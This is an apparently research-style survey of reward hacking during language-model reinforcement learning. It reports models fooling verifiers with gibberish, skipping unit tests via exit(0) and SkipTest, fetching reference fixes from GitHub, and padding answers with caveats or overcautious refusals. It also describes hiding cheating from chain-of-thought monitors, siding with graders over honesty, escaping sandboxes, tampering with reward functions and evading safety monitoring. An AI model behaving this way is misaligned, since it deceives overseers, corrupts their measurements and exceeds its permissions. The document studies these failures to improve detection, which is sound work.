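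For a clearer test, researchers would plant flaws in 10% of the graders, some unique to one task and some shared, that the starting model exploits in about 1% of rollouts on the affected tasks. They would then do two training runs of 4,000 steps each, with 256 tasks per step, one on a pool of 10,000 tasks and the other on 100,000. The first run would make about 102 passes over its pool and the second about 10. At each checkpoint, the training verifier and a held-out verifier would score the model's answers on training tasks and on new tasks with the same mix of flaws.

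If the policy memorises flaws specific to individual tasks, it should exploit them more in the smaller pool than in the larger one at the same training step, but this should not carry over to new tasks. An exploit that works across many tasks should spread at a similar rate in both pools and carry over to new tasks.

Changing the numbers in the training tasks would be another check. Suppose the same rounding mistake made many of the reference answers wrong. A policy that has memorised those answers will either repeat them on the altered problems or lose its advantage, while one that has learned the mistake will apply it to the new numbers.

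## When did exploits appear in openly documented training runs?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, recorded the clearest late exploit in an open training run. They trained a model on math problems, using a small verifier they had fine-tuned to grade its answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also graded a sample of answers. The two graders gave similar average scores for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's scores jumped while GPT-4o's did not, because the trained model had begun answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

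Other open reports are less exact about timing. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a policy fooled reward models that check math solutions, and gives step numbers for most of them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread hacking in models trained to answer questions about images, but doesn't give the step at which it began. *Gaia2* doesn't give a step for its judge exploit either.

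The last column of the table shows whether the researchers ran the same check earlier in the run, which distinguishes exploits that spread late from those people only noticed late.

| Exploit | Step at which it appeared | Run length | How researchers detected it | Same check earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols and gibberish, DeepscaleR math problems (Huang and colleagues) | About 450 | Not stated | GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training tasks | Yes, at each checkpoint |
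| Same verifier, Skywork-OR1 math problems | 400 | 700 | Same | Yes |
| Same verifier, WebInstruct-Verified science questions | About 200 | Not stated | Same | Yes |
| False credit from a weak judge, medical questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | Present at the first check, then grew | 475 | Three stronger judges graded answers to 300 test prompts | Yes, every 25 steps |
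| Appended problems, two reward models that judge each step (Rahman and colleagues) | 50–100 | Not stated | Benchmark accuracy fell to near zero | Yes |
| Appended problems, reward model that gives only a verdict | After 400 | Not stated | Same | Yes |
| Splitting solutions into more steps | Grew steadily, including from 80 to 270 | At least 270 | Average number of steps per solution | Yes |
| Identical wrong answers, majority-vote reward | After 150 | Not stated | Benchmark accuracy collapsed | Yes |
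| Code strings that overwhelmed a judge (*Gaia2*) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Refusing harmless requests (Yao and colleagues) | Not stated; quality fell steadily | Not stated | A larger vision model compared answers from before and after training | Yes |
| Correct format without better answers, chart questions | Not stated; reward rose quickly | Not stated | Accuracy compared with reward | Yes |
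| None named, INTELLECT-3 (Senghaas and colleagues) | – | About 600 | Benchmarks every 15 steps, but no published hack rate | – |

### The verifier that failed after 450 steps

Huang and colleagues used a language model as a verifier because programs that compare answers by fixed rules rejected about 14% of right answers, often for their form, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Those programs are hard to fool, and over 99% of the answers they accepted were right. The language model rechecked every answer the programs had rejected, as in INTELLECT-3's math verifier, so a wrong answer could earn reward by fooling the language model.

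The team fine-tuned that second model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it a better verifier by the usual measures. On a fixed test set of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no instruction training. To check for exploits, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the reference. Two people also graded 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The verifier had been trained on GPT-4o's judgments, so different grading standards can't easily explain why its scores diverged from GPT-4o's.

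With 1,000 answers, sampling error can move an average by about 3 percentage points. If the policy had given a one-symbol answer 1% of the time at step 300, the sample would have contained about ten of them, too few to separate the curves visibly. So step 450 is when the exploit became common, and the policy may have been using it occasionally long before. Searching the saved answers for single symbols would probably show whether it was.

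The run was also large for its step count, because each step used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each. By step 450, the policy had produced about 3.7 million rollouts, more than in INTELLECT-3's full run. Each of Huang's runs took about three days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 2,300 GPU-hours.

The same verifier failed on two other task pools. On Skywork-OR1, another set of math problems, its scores diverged from GPT-4o's at step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules recognised only 47% of correct answers on that pool, so more of the answers and more of the reward depended on the model that could be fooled. This may explain why the scores diverged earlier there.

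The damage from the exploit depended on the pool of training questions. The best checkpoint trained on DeepscaleR averaged 55.6 on math benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0 from training with rules alone, so a developer who kept that checkpoint would have lost little. Even the best checkpoint trained on the science questions scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 36.4 for the untrained model and 41.4 for training with rules alone.

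### Why was it exploited so late, and why only this one?

The verifier had this weakness from the first step. In a direct test on 471 problems with fake answers, it accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time and gibberish 10.6% of the time. At those rates, a symbol would be rewarded more often than a real attempt only on problems that the policy solves less than about 30% of the time. This may have slowed the exploit's spread, although the averages could hide problems on which a particular symbol nearly always passed.

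These acceptance rates don't explain which verifiers the policy exploited. Before fine-tuning, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, yet the scores it gave stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Another group's fine-tuned verifier accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time, but the policy trained with it on Skywork-OR1 did better than one trained with rules alone.

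Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the untuned verifier. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the same starting policy learned to exploit the tuned one. Chance or differences in the prompts may also have mattered. The prompt for untuned verifiers told them to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the one for tuned verifiers included the original question but left out that warning. If the training runs used these prompts, the difference alone could have led the tuned verifier to reward gibberish that the untuned one rejected.

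The team then tried xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in each of the six main categories of attack. Its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through step 550, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 math competition was at its highest at the end of the run. Step 550 is only about 100 steps past the point where the other verifier failed. The result is good evidence that xVerify was harder to exploit, but weaker evidence that it would have resisted exploitation in a run several times as long.

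### Judges that gave false credit from the beginning

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give a judge model a rubric listing the points a good response should cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data company Scale AI, compares training with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) to training with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The runs used the same settings and, within each subject, the same tasks.

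At each check, the researchers identified the rubric points that the judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They asked three stronger models whether those points deserved credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of the new credits that all three models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
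| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Each figure for the weak judge comes from a single run, but larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise on the medical questions, about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy earns false credits at a constant pace, because once real progress slows, the policy earns fewer new legitimate credits and the false ones make up more of the total. In these runs, though, the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350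 and then held steady.

The exploit appeared early in this run, although the harm came late. A 200-step pilot checked only on HealthBench would have ended at the peak, with scores rising throughout. Checking the same pilot with the three stronger judges would have revealed the problem almost immediately, since more than a third of the first new credits were false.

The type of false credit hardly changed during training. The judge gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or contained text on the right general topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often. The policy increasingly exploited errors that the judge had made from the start, with little sign that it discovered new ones.

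The *Gaia2* exploit looks more like a discovery. It occurred in search tasks, where the agent looks things up in simulated phone apps and then sends the user an answer. That message is the only action the verifier has to check. In the published example, the user asked which contact they had the most events with. The agent replied with a long string of template code with nested conditions, which contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. The growing complexity of these strings suggests that the policy improved the exploit gradually, but without step numbers we can't tell whether it emerged early or late in the run.

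Testing the verifier in advance might not have caught this. The Gaia2 team had automatic tests for the verifier, which it built by altering correct solutions in known ways, but it notes that such tests catch only the behaviours that someone anticipated.

### The same exploit at step 100 and step 400

Rahman and colleagues trained one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against three reward models built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One gave only a yes-or-no verdict on a solution, another judged every step before the verdict, and a third also wrote out its reasoning about each step. All three ended up rewarding the same exploit, in which the policy attempted the assigned problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve, and the reward model graded that one instead.

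With the two reward models that judged individual steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With the verdict-only model, training went smoothly until step 400, then suddenly collapsed. Accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero in all three cases. A 200-step pilot would have exposed the failure with the first two reward models but not with the third.

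The researchers don't explain the difference. The verdict-only model may have been harder to fool with most appended problems, which would explain why the policy took longer to find one that worked. Each reward model had only one run, so the policy could also have sampled the trick earlier in one of them by chance.

The team fixed this by requiring exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With those rules, training with the reward model that wrote out its reasoning gave an average of 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers.

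Two other exploits followed from the arithmetic of the reward. In one setup, the reward was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

A solution with one wrong step scores higher if it contains many more correct ones, so the policy began to split simple operations into pieces. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, with separate steps for parts of a basic addition. If one step is wrong in both versions, the longer solution earns only about 0.01 more. But because this recipe divided by the standard deviation, even that difference can determine the whole update when all rollouts for a problem get the same verdict.

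Another setup divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution. The policy then did the opposite and put its entire solution into a single step, since one correct step out of one earned 1.0. In both cases, a developer could have predicted the direction of the exploit from the formula before training, but not how many training steps it would take to appear.

The team also tried rewarding whichever answer was most common among 16 attempts, with no reference answer. At first, this did about as well as training on the correct answers. After 150 steps it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A reward based on the model's own confidence, which other researchers had proposed, also failed after about 150 steps, when the policy became confidently wrong.

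### Rewards for images that ignore the image

In one of the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model with 2 billion parameters answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its response. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. This gap is not very surprising, because the reward never depended on accuracy and rose so much mostly because the model seldom used the required format at the start. The experiment still shows that a steep rise in reward can be almost useless as a measure of performance on the task.

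The consequences were more serious in their safety experiment, where the model was supposed to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One version of the reward was based only on the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The reward rose while the quality of the answers steadily fell. By the end of training, a much larger vision model classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses as hacking, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a check against reference answers lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%.

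To find out whether training had caused the failures, the team looked separately at the responses that earned more reward than the model's responses had before reinforcement learning. Under several of the rewards, hacking was more common among these than among responses in general, which would not have happened if training had merely left old problems unfixed.

The choice of algorithm also affected how quickly an exploit spread. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and every other response earned −1. At 2 billion parameters, an algorithm called RLOO reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. This may be because the algorithms scale rewards differently. If one rollout in a group of eight uses the phrase, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven and gives it an advantage of 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage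 to 2.65, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. A short GRPO pilot could therefore miss an exploit that an equally short RLOO pilot would reveal.

### Three reasons for longer answers

Besides padding and more thorough reasoning, the way the training formula weights each token can make answers longer, even if the grader never makes a mistake. The version of GRPO that Rahman and colleagues used divides each response's advantage evenly among its tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 2,000, each token gets −1/500 in the shorter answer and −1/2,000 in the longer one. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly per token, and over many updates wrong answers tend to become longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because training reinforces each token of a short one more strongly.

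The Dr. GRPO variant removes this division by length. INTELLECT-3's formula also avoids the problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, so a token counts equally in a long response and a short one. Length growth caused by the formula should appear mainly in wrong answers, and it should shrink when developers change the formula but not the grader.

The rubric experiments provide good evidence of padding that a grader rewards. On the medical questions, the average response grew to 4.1 times its original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. Both runs used the same algorithm and settings, so the algorithm's formula can't explain the difference, although there was only one run with each judge.

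Much of the remaining growth probably came from the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in a response, and less than 9% was for accuracy or for leaving something out. Three leading models compared the original model's responses with those of the final policy trained with the strong judge. They chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

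A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem here, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly. The study's main measure of exploitation can't detect the padding either, since its three reference models use the same rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reveals the padding only through a separate evaluation that doesn't use the rubrics.

INTELLECT-3 is a more likely example of helpful growth in response length. Its formula doesn't favour long wrong answers, most of its tasks have checkable results, and its benchmark scores improved during training. This evidence is indirect, but developers could test it by limiting a late checkpoint to the response lengths of an early one. A sharp fall in accuracy on a gold reward would suggest that the policy was using the extra text, while little change would suggest that much of it was unnecessary.

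### What a long run without a reported exploit can tell us

Senghaas and colleagues name no exploit and give no hack rate in their account of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning. They published the model's scores on five benchmarks, measured every 15 steps for about 600 steps. The benchmarks cover competition math, programming, science and a mixed set of very hard questions. Scores on all five generally rose, and the team saw no sign of a plateau.

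These scores make a takeover like the one in Huang's run very unlikely, because a policy that answered most problems with gibberish would have done badly on the math benchmarks. But the benchmarks would probably miss an exploit that affected only a small share of tasks, or one the policy used only where it recognised the grader.

The five benchmarks also don't cover every kind of task in the training mix. None resembles the software engineering tasks, in which the policy could take up to 200 turns running commands and editing files in a code repository, and the repository's own tests determined the reward. Those tasks offer far more opportunities for tampering than a math question does.

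The team could have hidden an exploit, as well as slowed it down, by removing tasks that the policy always solved. If an exploit worked every time on a task, that task would soon have left the pool, and anyone who later sampled from the active tasks would not have seen it. The removed tasks would be a good place to look for exploits. The developers had already estimated the difficulty of many tasks with a smaller model, so they could search for tasks that the smaller model almost never solved but the policy suddenly solved every time.

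An exploit raises the reward or keeps it high, but in some late failures the reward falls. Senghaas and colleagues saw the reward and all their other measurements collapse under an algorithm called GSPO in a comparison that ran for about 400 steps. They warn that small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can also crash a run after several days. Gibberish alone isn't enough to identify an exploit. Huang's policy earned reward for its gibberish, whereas the verifier in the run on a single wind-speed problem didn't check the gibberish.

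## What have AI developers disclosed about exploits in their own large runs?

The companies with the largest training runs publish much less about them than the open projects do. Several have described exploits in production runs, but they rarely give step numbers or hack rates. In some cases an exploit clearly spread during the run, while in others staff may have noticed it late.

### Two test-skipping exploits at OpenAI

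*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a training run for what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model edited code repositories and had to make all the unit tests pass (short programs that each check one piece of code). It found two ways to do this without writing working code. One was to call exit(0), which ended the session before all the tests had run because of a bug in the environment. The other was to raise an exception called SkipTest, which makes the testing software skip a test instead of failing it. Both exploits spread to nearly every training environment, then quickly became rare after the team patched the flaws.

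Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so the team could search for them in rollouts from the whole run. Because they used the same detector throughout, the results are good evidence that exploits became common during a production run. Baker and colleagues say that such exploits spread quickly once they emerge, but they don't say how far into the run this happened, so we can't tell whether a pilot of a few hundred steps would have caught them.

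The team also had GPT-4o monitor the rollouts during training. When it could read the model's reasoning, it flagged 95% of the rollouts that used either exploit. When it saw only the model's actions and final output, it flagged 60% overall and 40% of those that used exit(0). The researchers spotted exit(0) at about the same time as the monitor, but the monitor found SkipTest before they did. It also flagged tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution or reading the expected answers out of the test files.

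Even a detector that never changes can give a misleading curve. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in environments where it could edit the tests, and used GPT-4o to look for cheating by reading only the model's reasoning. The monitor caught a growing share of the cheating, and nearly all of it by the end, because the model's reasoning described the cheating more openly. If the true hack rate doubled from 20% to 40% while the monitor went from catching half of the hacks to catching all of them, the flagged rate would quadruple from 10% to 40%.

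In the same environments, the model learned an exploit that probably would not have appeared in a short run. The team added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed cheating. After modest training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. After more training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor no longer detected the cheating. Developers who had stopped early would have had good reason to adopt the monitor as part of the reward. However, this was not a frontier run, and the researchers had deliberately made the environments easy to exploit.

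Baker and colleagues also report that OpenAI's models found more complex and harder-to-detect exploits as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, though they call this anecdotal. The later models were presumably also more capable to begin with, so longer training may not be the only cause.

### OpenAI's o3 and its beliefs about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found that o3's reasoning about grading increased during part of its training, but they found very little successful hacking. In tests of behaviour such as honesty, the share of rollouts in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment environments. In tests of engineering skill, that share stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about scoring and monitoring increased in both kinds of test, and a similar increase occurred in newer OpenAI runs.

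In a test that pressures the model to falsify logs, reasoning about graders became more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more. Misbehaviour didn't necessarily increase with reasoning about graders. In another test, which checks whether the model gives a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started.

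A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) measured this by changing a model's beliefs and observing its behaviour. They used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. For each belief they wanted to instil, they generated about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos.

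One set of documents might claim that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of the checkpoint on those documents and another copy on documents that claimed the reverse. They then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

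A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The main results use log-odds instead of percentages so that they can still show a change in a feature the model already uses almost every time.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. It changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The increase was clear in short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain in two other tests.

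The researchers also used the promise test to study honesty. The model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs it to finish its task. For this test, the documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the model broke its promise.

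| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues applied the same procedure to each checkpoint, so this is good evidence of a real change during training, and not only of late detection. But the change was in a disposition they call reward-seeking, not in the use of a particular exploit. A model can learn a narrow exploit, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about its grader, and a reward-seeking model has nothing to exploit if its grader is sound.

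Some of this behaviour was already common at the early checkpoint. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, both checkpoints searched for the grader and read it in up to a third of rollouts. The grader's preferences were mentioned in 30% of transcripts at one checkpoint and 32% at the other, and 39% and 42% of final actions were aimed at the grader. An audit that counted such actions would have found many of them early but might have missed the increase that the synthetic documents revealed.

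One commenter questioned how much the results say about released models, since safety training should make a model more loyal to its developer, and since it is odd to imagine OpenAI's leadership having a strict policy on quotation marks. The second point isn't very damaging, because the grader's supposed preferences were equally arbitrary and the effect also appeared with honesty, which a developer plausibly cares about. The first point is more serious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the end of o3's capabilities training with the version that OpenAI released, and the results differed greatly between tests:

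| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score would block release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become better motivated or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

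As a check on their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. So learning to hack can make a model more reward-seeking, but the comparison doesn't test whether a reward-seeking model later discovers more exploits.

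*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, also describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Much of the post is about cheating during training, which the company suspects contributed to the incidents.

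Its earliest example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic says had a tendency to hack rewards that the company did not detect until late in training. The tendency may have been present for most of the run, so this doesn't show that it emerged late. Anthropic doesn't report testing earlier checkpoints for it.

Anthropic noticed a problem sooner in February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to add excessive caveats and disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the environments to prevent it from recurring.

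This is better evidence that an exploit emerged during a run, because Anthropic could compare the model with an earlier checkpoint without the behaviour. The model took at most about three days to go from little or no sign of the behaviour to a level that staff noticed. At INTELLECT-3's pace of about 1,500 seconds per step, three days would be roughly 170 steps, although Anthropic's steps may take much more or less time. The company doesn't say how long the run had lasted by then. A moderately long pilot might have revealed the behaviour if it emerged in the first week, but almost no pilot would have if it emerged after two months.

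The notes and the caveats may also have spread for different reasons. The caveats earned reward directly, but the notes to an absent reviewer may have earned none on the tasks where they looked strangest, and spread there only because they were rewarded on other tasks. If so, a pilot run that left out the environments with a reviewer would never have produced the notes, however long it ran.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them. Its automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review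 process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The flaws included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so the share of environments that a model could exploit may have been much smaller. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws any model had found, or when.

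Anthropic also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct software warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Dating an exploit from the day a company acted on it would therefore put its emergence too late.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

To find out how such flaws affect a model, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger sizes, on 80 of its own defective environments. In some of these environments, monitoring had detected reward hacking during at least one real training run. In the others, reviewers had found that hacking was possible.

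After this training, the model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve it. In simulations, where another language model generated the results of its actions, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and external systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several released models, and none behaved as badly.

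This before-and-after comparison shows that training on these environments caused the change, but not when it happened. The model might have become dangerous within the first few dozen steps or only near the end. The test also used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training, which mixes them with many sound ones.

Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and the experiment makes that plausible. Critics of this approach replied that a model trained only in repaired environments might be honest, or might just have learned that cheating rarely earns reward there. In that second case, it could cheat after release, where the incentives differ. Anthropic doesn't claim that repairing environments is enough. It says cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, and that separate alignment training can also substantially reduce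 reward hacking.

### Which behaviours grow during Claude's training?

Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain some information on timing. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, Claude Opus 4.8 was already speculating early in training about what a hypothetical grader might check, and adjusting its answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activations also found signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words, even though the prompt did not mention grading.

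In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. The difference between the model's internal representations of easy-to-exploit and hard-to-exploit environments also grew. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. These findings concern awareness of a grader, which may come long before any exploit.

Some undesirable behaviour doesn't increase with training. In a later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing its task. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic concluded that its environments probably do not directly reward this habit. Behaviour that occurs at a constant low rate like this is easy to mistake for behaviour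 that emerges late in training.

For that assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. It first used simple signs of internet access to narrow them to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. With records on that scale, the company could probably also check the early part of a run for a newly discovered exploit.

### DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards

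Developers that release their models' weights tend to disclose more about their training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model that made this kind of training widely known. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Fixed rules determined the reward for mathematics, code and logic, while a reward model estimated how helpful answers to general requests were. DeepSeek used the reward model only in the last 400 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

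DeepSeek reported a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The company had trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that the preferred answers were not generally longer than the rejected ones. This removed an obvious bias toward longer answers, but the policy still learned to increase its reward without becoming more useful.

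The two curves are evidence that the damage built up as training continued, but they don't show when the first exploit appeared. If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 rollouts, the last 400 steps produced about 205,000 rollouts. At that batch size, a pilot of 62,000 rollouts, the size of INTELLECT-3's web-search pilot, would have covered only about 120 steps of training with the helpfulness reward.

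How late an exploit appears also depends on where one starts counting. An exploit of the helpfulness reward that took hold at step 1,600 of a 1,700-step run would look very late, but the policy would have been training on that reward for only 300 steps, since step 1,300. A 300-step pilot with the same reward might have revealed the exploit, unless it needed skills the model acquired in the first 1,300 steps.

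The limit seems to have prevented the worst damage in the released model. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the final stage. The largest improvements, however, came on AlpacaEval (from 62.1% to 87.6%) and ArenaHard (from 75.6% to 92.3%), where a language model picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek had built its reward model from comparisons in the ArenaHard format, also judged by a language model. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better match to such judges' preferences, and these two benchmarks cannot be used to separate that from real helpfulness.

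DeepSeek concludes that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. It limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps for tasks without a reliable verifier.

### Coding models that looked up the answer

Many coding tasks use bugs that the developers of real GitHub projects have already fixed. If the fix is still somewhere in the environment, a model can copy it. Three open-weight projects reported this exploit in 2026, having encountered it at different points in their work.

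The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new exploits that emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The Qwen team had removed the links and labels that led to later versions of the code in task repositories, but the model reconnected its local copy to GitHub or downloaded the project again with tools such as git clone and curl. The model also needed internet access for legitimate work such as installing packages, so the team couldn't turn it off altogether. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word associated with downloading, and told the model that the action was prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team reported that hacking had effectively disappeared.

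The team attributes the new exploits to the model's growing ability. That fits exploits that need several skills, but longer sessions may be a simpler contributing cause. During the same training, the average session grew from 50 turns to 130, giving the model more chances to try an exploit. If the model tries to fetch the fix in one turn out of 1,000, about 4.9% of 50-turn sessions contain an attempt, compared with 12.2% of 130-turn sessions. The hack rate would more than double even if the model were no more inclined to cheat on any given turn.

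Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of leak in the official environments for SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks. In an experiment with the open model Qwen3-32B, the team left the leak in place and tracked attempts to use it during training by counting suspicious commands, such as one that lists a project's entire history. This method works equally well on early and late rollouts. But it counts attempts whether or not they succeed, can flag innocent uses of the same commands, and misses exploits that use other commands.

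Xiaomi removed the leaks from its own training environments and says it repeatedly confirmed that its model did not hack. That confirmation covers only the exploits the team knew how to look for, and the agent search before MiMo-V2.6 later found many that Xiaomi had not observed.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied reference solutions in early experiments, so this exploit does not always come late. In one case the model used an ordinary Git command to display the official fix for a bug in the Django web framework. In others it copied finished code from a build folder or a second copy of the source. Some of these rollouts came from evaluations, not training. The developers deleted the leftover code and the Git history that revealed fixes. They also restored protected test files before scoring so that edits to the tests could not affect the result.

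The difference between *Maco-RL* and the Qwen report is probably due in large part to which routes to the answer were still open. The models in *Maco-RL* could find it on the same machine with one or two commands. The Qwen team had already closed the easiest route, so its model had to work out that it could restore the connection to GitHub. If so, a late exploit can be partly a result of earlier repairs, because developers remove the exploits that short runs reveal and those that remain take longer to find.

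Baker and colleagues also worry that by fixing only the flaws their monitor could detect, they may have been pushing the model towards exploits the monitor would miss. They had no evidence that this was happening.

### What can outsiders check?

None of these developers reports comparing hack rates between a pilot and a full run on the same flawed environments, so readers mostly have to infer whether the pilots gave false reassurance. Companies also choose which episodes to publish, and they have more reason to report an exploit that forced them to discard three days of training than one that a pilot caught and staff fixed the same day. The published cases may therefore make late exploits look more typical than they are. On the other hand, companies can't disclose exploits they haven't noticed, which may include the most subtle ones and those that emerged latest in training.

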